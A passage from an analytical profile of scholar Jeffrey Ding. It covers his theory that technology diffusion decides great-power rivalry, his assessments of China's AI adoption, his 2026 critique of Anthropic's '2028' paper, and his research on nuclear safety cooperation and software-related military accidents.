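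Those two figures are inconsistent. Ding put Japan's population at about half of America's, and half of 85 percent is about 43 percent, not 71. The higher number presumably uses market exchange rates, at a time when the yen was very strong. Kang therefore seems right that Japan was never likely to have the larger economy. But his objection weakens Ding's argument about productivity less, because Japan was close enough to overtake the United States on that measure and did not, even though it led in electronics.

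Kang's other explanation was that Japan became complacent and avoided economic reforms. By his figures, its economy grew by less than 1 percent a year between 1990 and 2019. Ding did not answer this point, but stagnation could have slowed the adoption of computers rather than resulted from it, because firms in a stagnant economy have less reason to buy computers and reorganise around them.

### The statistical test and the role of politics

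Ding had only three cases, which he had chosen because they involved great powers, so he added a statistical test with a much larger group of countries. He found that countries with better training for software engineers generally used computers more.

The result supports the first half of his theory, that broad training helps a technology spread. The second half, that this spread lets one great power overtake another, still depends on the historical cases, because most of the countries in the test were never contenders.

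The test also helps answer an objection from Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen of the University of California, Irvine. They wrote that Ding does not say precisely which institutions work, and that he risks inferring good institutions from the fact that diffusion happened. Ding accepted that he had not specified them. He said their form has changed over time, from evening lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees, but their function of spreading engineering knowledge more widely has stayed the same. On its own, this reply is nearly circular, because one could call any institution effective once the technology had spread. The statistical test avoids the problem by measuring training separately from computer use. But it covers only one technology, and a government preparing for the next one would still have to guess what kind of training to fund.

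Wei and Solingen also thought Ding paid too little attention to the world outside each country. Modern firms depend on foreign suppliers, platforms and technical standards, so a state may be unable to spread a technology at home if another state controls part of it. Ding had helped define this dependency logic in the 2021 paper, so it is surprising that he did not address the point in his reply.

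Drezner's broadest complaint was that the theory is "devoid of politics". Spreading a technology creates winners and losers, and Ding says little about how governments should handle them. The benefits also arrive decades later, after the politicians who paid for them have left office. Ding agreed that the politics needed more research. He suggested that diffusion is politically difficult partly because its benefits are scattered among many people, who have less reason to lobby for it. Support for a single industry benefits a few firms that know they stand to gain. He thought decentralised systems of science and education might cope better, because they can respond faster to changing demand for skills.

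He was less willing to accept that the theory is useless to policymakers. He cited the training programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, an American law that supports the semiconductor industry, as the right kind of long-term investment, provided the government carries them out in full. Leaders can also learn from the theory what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers. Beyond that, he said, his job was to find out how technology affects the rise and fall of great powers, and it was up to leaders to act on the answer.

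A reviewer for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, was more enthusiastic. The reviewer found the Japanese case especially effective and concluded that, if Ding is even partly right, more federal money for research will not ultimately decide which superpower dominates the century. The history does not support so strong a conclusion. Britain in the first industrial revolution and the United States in the third were major inventors as well as good adopters, so the cases provide little evidence about how a great power would fare if it spread technology well but invented little.

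## George Washington University and his views on AI competition (2022–2026)

Ding has taught at George Washington University since 2022, and his newsletter still described him as an assistant professor in late May 2026. His faculty page lists two courses, one on AI and other emerging technologies in international politics, and one on the politics of China's innovation system. He has sat on GovAI's board since 2025.

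Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, made Ding an AI2050 Early Career Fellow in 2023 to study how countries and companies compete and cooperate over AI. Its co-founder Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had co-written *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, a report that Ding has repeatedly criticised. Ding has also been a China Fellow at the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank.

### The diffusion deficit

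Ding's book explains how great powers rose in the past. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, published online in 2023 and in print in 2024, he asked whether China is about to become a science and technology superpower. He thought most assessments counted the wrong things, such as patents, scientific papers and spending on research and development (R&D). These show a country's innovation capacity, or how good it is at inventing. Its diffusion capacity is its ability to spread inventions through the economy, wherever they came from. Ding says a country that is good at inventing but poor at adopting inventions has a "diffusion deficit", and he expects its economy to grow more slowly than its inventions alone would suggest.

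He explained his measurements to the USCC in February 2023, in *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*. He took indicators from the World Intellectual Property Organization's Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries, and sorted them into two groups, innovation and diffusion. The innovation group included the quality of a country's top three universities and the R&D spending of its top three companies, while the diffusion group included links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's rankings within each group. The table shows the results and his other main figures.

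| Measure | Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation capacity, average world rank | 2020 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion capacity, average world rank | 2020 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| Access to and use of information technology, world rank | 2017 | 83 | 16 |
| Firms using cloud computing | 2018 | Less than half the US rate | Over 85 percent |
| Universities that Ding counts as able to train average AI engineers | 2020–2021 | 29 | 159 |

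China ranks almost level with the United States at inventing technology but about 20 places behind at spreading it. Both countries rank lower at spreading technology than at inventing it, China by 33 places and the United States by 15. The choice of indicators may explain part of these gaps. A very large country has a good chance of having three excellent universities and three companies with huge research budgets, but links between businesses and universities don't grow with population in the same way. China's gap is still more than twice America's, though China's size probably exaggerates it.

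The information technology ranking was already old when Ding presented it, and he used it again in September 2024, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024). The problem with the university count is that it measures research, the kind of evidence Ding warns against when others use it. A university qualifies if it employs at least one researcher who has published at least one paper at a leading AI conference.

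The cloud figures suit his argument better, because many firms get their AI through rented computing. In *China's AI Implementation Gap* (2024), Ding attributed part of the shortfall to the Chinese government, whose censorship and rules on keeping data in the country make foreign cloud services hard for small businesses to use. Large state-owned companies also hesitate to put their data in any cloud.

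Ding uses the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1970 as a historical warning. It launched the first satellite, and by 1970 it spent a larger share of its national product on R&D than any other country. American policymakers worried that it was producing about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. Yet in one comparison across nine fields, it ranked first among countries at pioneering innovations and last at adopting them. In 1969 the CIA could find no major branch of industry in which the average Soviet technology matched that of the United States or Western Europe. By the 1970s Soviet productivity growth was slowing.

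Ding's other case is the American rise in the second industrial revolution, which his book also covers.

The Soviet case is good evidence that research statistics can mislead. It is weaker evidence about China's future, because Soviet factory managers answered to planners and had little reason to adopt better methods, whereas most Chinese firms have competitors. Ding told the USCC that his claim is limited to long-run economic growth and that inventions may rightly come first in judging prestige, control of supply chains or military power.

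### Advice to Washington and the 2023 judgment of Chinese models

Ding told the USCC that its 2022 report had used the word "innovation" 146 times and "diffusion" twice. On 19 September 2023, in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, he told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that its 2022 report on protecting American innovation did not contain the words "diffusion" or "adoption".

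He gave both bodies much the same advice. They should stay calm about China, since America's lead was likely to last. Congress should revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it from 1972 to 1995, to get more balanced comparisons of the two countries. The government should also spend more on spreading technology, through community colleges that train AI workers and centres that help small businesses adopt AI. He also told the senators that American rules on AI would not let China race ahead.

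That last point came from "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess", which Ding had published in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023 with Jenny Xiao and Helen Toner, one of his co-authors on the Kai-Fu Lee review. They wrote that in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, China "trails years, not months" behind its competitors. They blamed political limits on speech, a shortage of good Chinese-language training data and China's reliance on Western labs to open up new approaches. Chips were another weakness, since 17 of the Chinese models Ding and Xiao had studied used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three used Chinese-made ones.

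The estimate that the American lead was years long soon went out of date. Chinese labs released more than 100 large language models in the first half of 2023. In his 2024 essay on the implementation gap, Ding reported that some Chinese models had recently beaten their strongest Western competitors on certain benchmarks. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) put the American lead at "at least several months", and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had no reason to exaggerate China's progress.

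The argument about chips has held up better. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the total computing power produced by Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, equals 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. However, the Chinese company DeepSeek has optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips, according to a commentary from Harvard Kennedy School.

Ding responded to better Chinese models by putting more weight on adoption. In 2023 he had told the senators that China was behind in both building and using large language models. In the 2024 essay he accepted that China had become more competitive at building them, and relied mainly on evidence that its companies were not using them. The Chinese technology outlet Leiphone had described an "impassable chasm" between the models and industry. Models performed poorly on specialised industrial tasks, adapting them was expensive, and companies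 had no good way to compare them. Ding acknowledged that other countries had the same difficulty. In an April 2024 survey, only 7 percent of Americans and 1 percent of Japanese used ChatGPT every day.

He kept part of his earlier view. In December 2024, he told EIG that the "illusion" in the article's title was the belief that China was poised to overtake the United States, and he still called China "very much a fast follower".

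In 2024 he also made the argument in *Foreign Affairs*, in "The Innovation Fallacy". Knowt's study notes, *The Innovation Fallacy*, describe the fallacy as essentially leading-sector theory. Ding thought leaders in both Washington and Beijing were at risk of making this mistake. He wrote for the Foreign Policy Research Institute that September that much of the American effort to hold back China's technology rested on it. He wanted Washington to worry less about being overtaken and more about how China might behave as a "peaking power" in a long economic slowdown.

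### Whether the deficit has lasted

The Chinese government now has policies aimed at the weakness Ding described. As Anthropic notes, its AI+ Initiative gives high priority to bringing AI into the economy and the state. So does its support for "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the Chinese developers' interest in other kinds of progress partly to this official focus and partly to the constraints on their industry. If Ding's theory is right, these policies are sensible, and their success would make his diagnosis of China obsolete. But the policies are only evidence of what the government wants. In April 2026, Ding devoted an issue of ChinAI to industry gossip that included "overhyped embodied AI".

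Ding's most recent adoption figure is in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI on 26 May 2026. It puts the share of Chinese businesses using cloud computing at half the American share. That is close to the ratio he had reported for 2018, so on this measure China has hardly caught up. But cloud use is an indirect measure of AI adoption, because a company can run a downloaded model on its own computers, and employees can use a chatbot on their phones, without the firm making serious use of the cloud. Ding did not directly compare how many firms in each country use AI, and for what, which would be a much better test of his claim.

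Chinese models have meanwhile spread abroad. Many are "open-weight", meaning anyone can download and run them, and American companies use them. Ding cites the American AI company Perplexity, which offers subscribers Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI. Perplexity had earlier offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove its censorship.

The spread of Chinese models around the world is compatible with Ding's view that China is bad at diffusion, because he uses the term to mean how well a country adopts technology at home. When an American firm builds a product on a Chinese model, the productivity gain goes mostly to the United States. In his 2023 testimony, Ding cited an estimate that 93 percent of productivity growth in a group of rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. On that view, open Chinese models may help the country that is better at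 using them.

In a scenario from the Harvard Kennedy School commentary, DeepSeek and Huawei build a joint system of chips, models and applications and export it to poorer countries, where low prices matter most. This would make other states dependent on Chinese suppliers, so China could gain influence even if it gained little productivity. Ding and Dafoe described the danger of such dependence in their work on strategic assets, but Ding's measure of diffusion does not include it.

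The openness may not last either. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable, and according to Anthropic, Chinese labs already keep their best models to themselves. This would make the models harder to obtain for foreigners and for small Chinese firms that can't pay much.

### The dispute with Anthropic

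ChinAI still consists mainly of translations and commentary. Its subjects in the spring of 2026 included DeepSeek's V4 model, surveillance in Chinese universities and the prospects for Chinese computing without American chips. The May issue on Anthropic was instead Ding's own long polemic against the paper *2028*, which the company had published 12 days earlier.

Anthropic's case begins with computing power. American and allied companies make the best AI chips, and US export controls limit how many reach China. Anthropic thinks Chinese labs have stayed close because they have talented researchers, exploit loopholes in the controls and train their models to mimic American ones ("distillation"). If Washington closed the loopholes and stopped the distillation, democracies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, when Anthropic expects "transformative" AI to have arrived.

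If the US government did nothing, China might catch up or pull ahead. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to carry out surveillance and repression, and Anthropic fears that powerful AI would remove that limit. It also thinks a close race would tempt companies in both countries to skip safety precautions. It supports talks with China about AI safety and argues that a comfortable American lead would make them more productive.

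Ding and Anthropic agree on more than Ding's tone suggests. Anthropic counts domestic adoption as one of four fronts in the competition and warns that the word "race" is misleading because there is no finish line. But it considers the models' intelligence most important, while Ding gives priority to their spread.

Ding compared the paper to religious dogma and listed seven assumptions that he considered unfounded:

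- Transformative AI will arrive within two years, so the contest will be decided in that time.
- Its capabilities will spread almost immediately.
- If Chinese models are about as good as American ones, China will win on adoption.
- The only possible futures are democratic AI under Anthropic's leadership and authoritarian AI.
- The Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself.
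- Chinese labs depend on large-scale distillation.
- Close competition discourages responsible development.

On the first, Ding joked that people in AI governance had been telling him since 2017 that human-level AI was two years away. He noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written in January 2025 that it would come in 2026 or 2027, and asked why the date had moved to 2028. It may not have moved, because a company that expects something in 2027 can also expect it to have arrived by 2028. The joke is also somewhat weaker given what models like Mythos Preview can now do.

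The third assumption goes further than Anthropic's paper, which says only that China *could* overcome weaker models if it adopted AI faster. Ding's own theory supports that claim, but he replied that China is unlikely to adopt AI faster. Besides the cloud figures, he cited his forthcoming article on how far countries share research, technology, facilities and finance between their civilian and military industries. He found that China lags well behind the United States in such sharing, although many American officials believe the opposite.

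The second assumption matters most. Anthropic wrote that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding answered that he had found in his book slow diffusion across more than ten general-purpose technologies, and that electricity took decades to change armed forces. He added that Anthropic's source for "weeks" was about development cycles in the war in Ukraine, where he thinks people have exaggerated AI's role in drones.

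Ding argued that a whole economy or army will need a long time to reorganise around AI, even if AI increasingly speeds up its own development and adoption in a way electricity could not. His evidence was an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. Even at a leading AI company, these three people had to reorganise their work a great deal. Their main job became designing the environment in which the AI agents worked and checking the results, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code.

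The example shows that reorganisation is still necessary, but not that it takes decades, since the team evidently managed it much faster than factory owners adapted to electric motors. One reader, who had learned a lot from Ding's book, commented below the essay that Ding was not taking seriously the prospect of massive improvement in a short time.

Anthropic's paper contains a harder case for Ding. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Ding mentioned their work with the model only in a footnote, as evidence that their systems were already fairly secure. For his theory, it probably matters more that they already fixed bugs as part of their work, so they could use the new tool at once. AI may spread within weeks where it fits existing work but take many years where people have to redesign the work around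 it.

Export controls slow China down now, but Ding thinks they also encourage it to develop its own advanced chips and supply chains. The longer AI takes to change national power, the more that lasting effect matters relative to the temporary slowdown. Anthropic replies to this kind of argument that Beijing began its big chip programmes years before the controls, and that those programmes are still far behind American and allied technology.

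Ding was less thorough on some other points. He conceded that Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might give the government early access to a model like Mythos, though he found the rules ambiguous. On distillation, he questioned whether a company that had paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books should complain, a point that has no bearing on whether the distillation took place.

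### Safety between rivals

Ding objected to the seventh assumption, arguing that a large American lead would not necessarily make AI safer and that tighter chip controls would make cooperation with China harder. He has studied such cooperation in an article on nuclear weapons, and has written two others on how accidents happen and how industries prevent them.

"Keep Your Enemies Safer" (2024) starts from a puzzle. An accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion anywhere would threaten everyone, so experienced nuclear states should want to share the technology that prevents one, but they have done so only sometimes. Using interviews and archives, Ding compared four cases:

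| Recipient | Period | Technology | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |

Earlier explanations looked at motives, such as the political cost of helping a rival or the fear of spreading weapons technology. Ding argues that the technology itself also matters. During the Cold War, the United States could share simple methods even with its main enemy. Complex methods depend on know-how that scientists have to pass on in person, which they can do without giving away secrets only if they trust each other. American and Russian scientists built that trust through a long-running programme of technical exchange. With four cases, it is hard to separate the effect of trust among scientists from that of relations between their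 governments, which also differed. Still, the finding implies that if AI safety methods turn out to be complex, the United States and China would need to start technical contacts well before they had anything sensitive to share.

"Machine Failing" (2024) is about how software contributes to military accidents. Existing theories focus on the organisations that operate dangerous systems. Ding studied how the software was bought and designed, sometimes decades before an accident, when armed forces often hand development to contractors and give the people who will use it little say. He examined the American warship *Vincennes*'s downing of an Iranian airliner in 1988, Patriot missile attacks on friendly forces in 2003, the collision of the destroyer *McCain* in 2017, and software upgrades during the 2021 airlift from Kabul. He concluded that flaws in acquisition and development help cause accidents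 that people tend to blame on decisions made in the moment. Requiring a human to approve every attack would therefore not be enough if that person is working with a badly designed display.

In "Reputation Collectives" (2026), Ding and Dennis Li asked why China, which many analysts consider the most likely source of a major accident with a new technology, has such a good safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power. They credit international industry associations. After a nuclear accident, the public distrusts every nuclear operator, so well-run companies have a reason to help the worst ones. Their associations fund improvements at the weaker companies and shield those companies from public shaming. Certification clubs, by contrast, set strict standards and deny their benefits to companies outside the club. Ding and Li compared the two approaches across Chinese firms in nuclear power,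 aviation and chemicals.

They think the findings could help people who manage the risks of AI. That would depend on whether AI companies share a reputation in the same way. A disaster caused by one lab's model might turn the public against all AI labs, or it might send customers to a competitor, in which case the other labs would have little reason to help. Secrecy is another difficulty. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. An association that shields its members from criticism could make them safer without making them more open.
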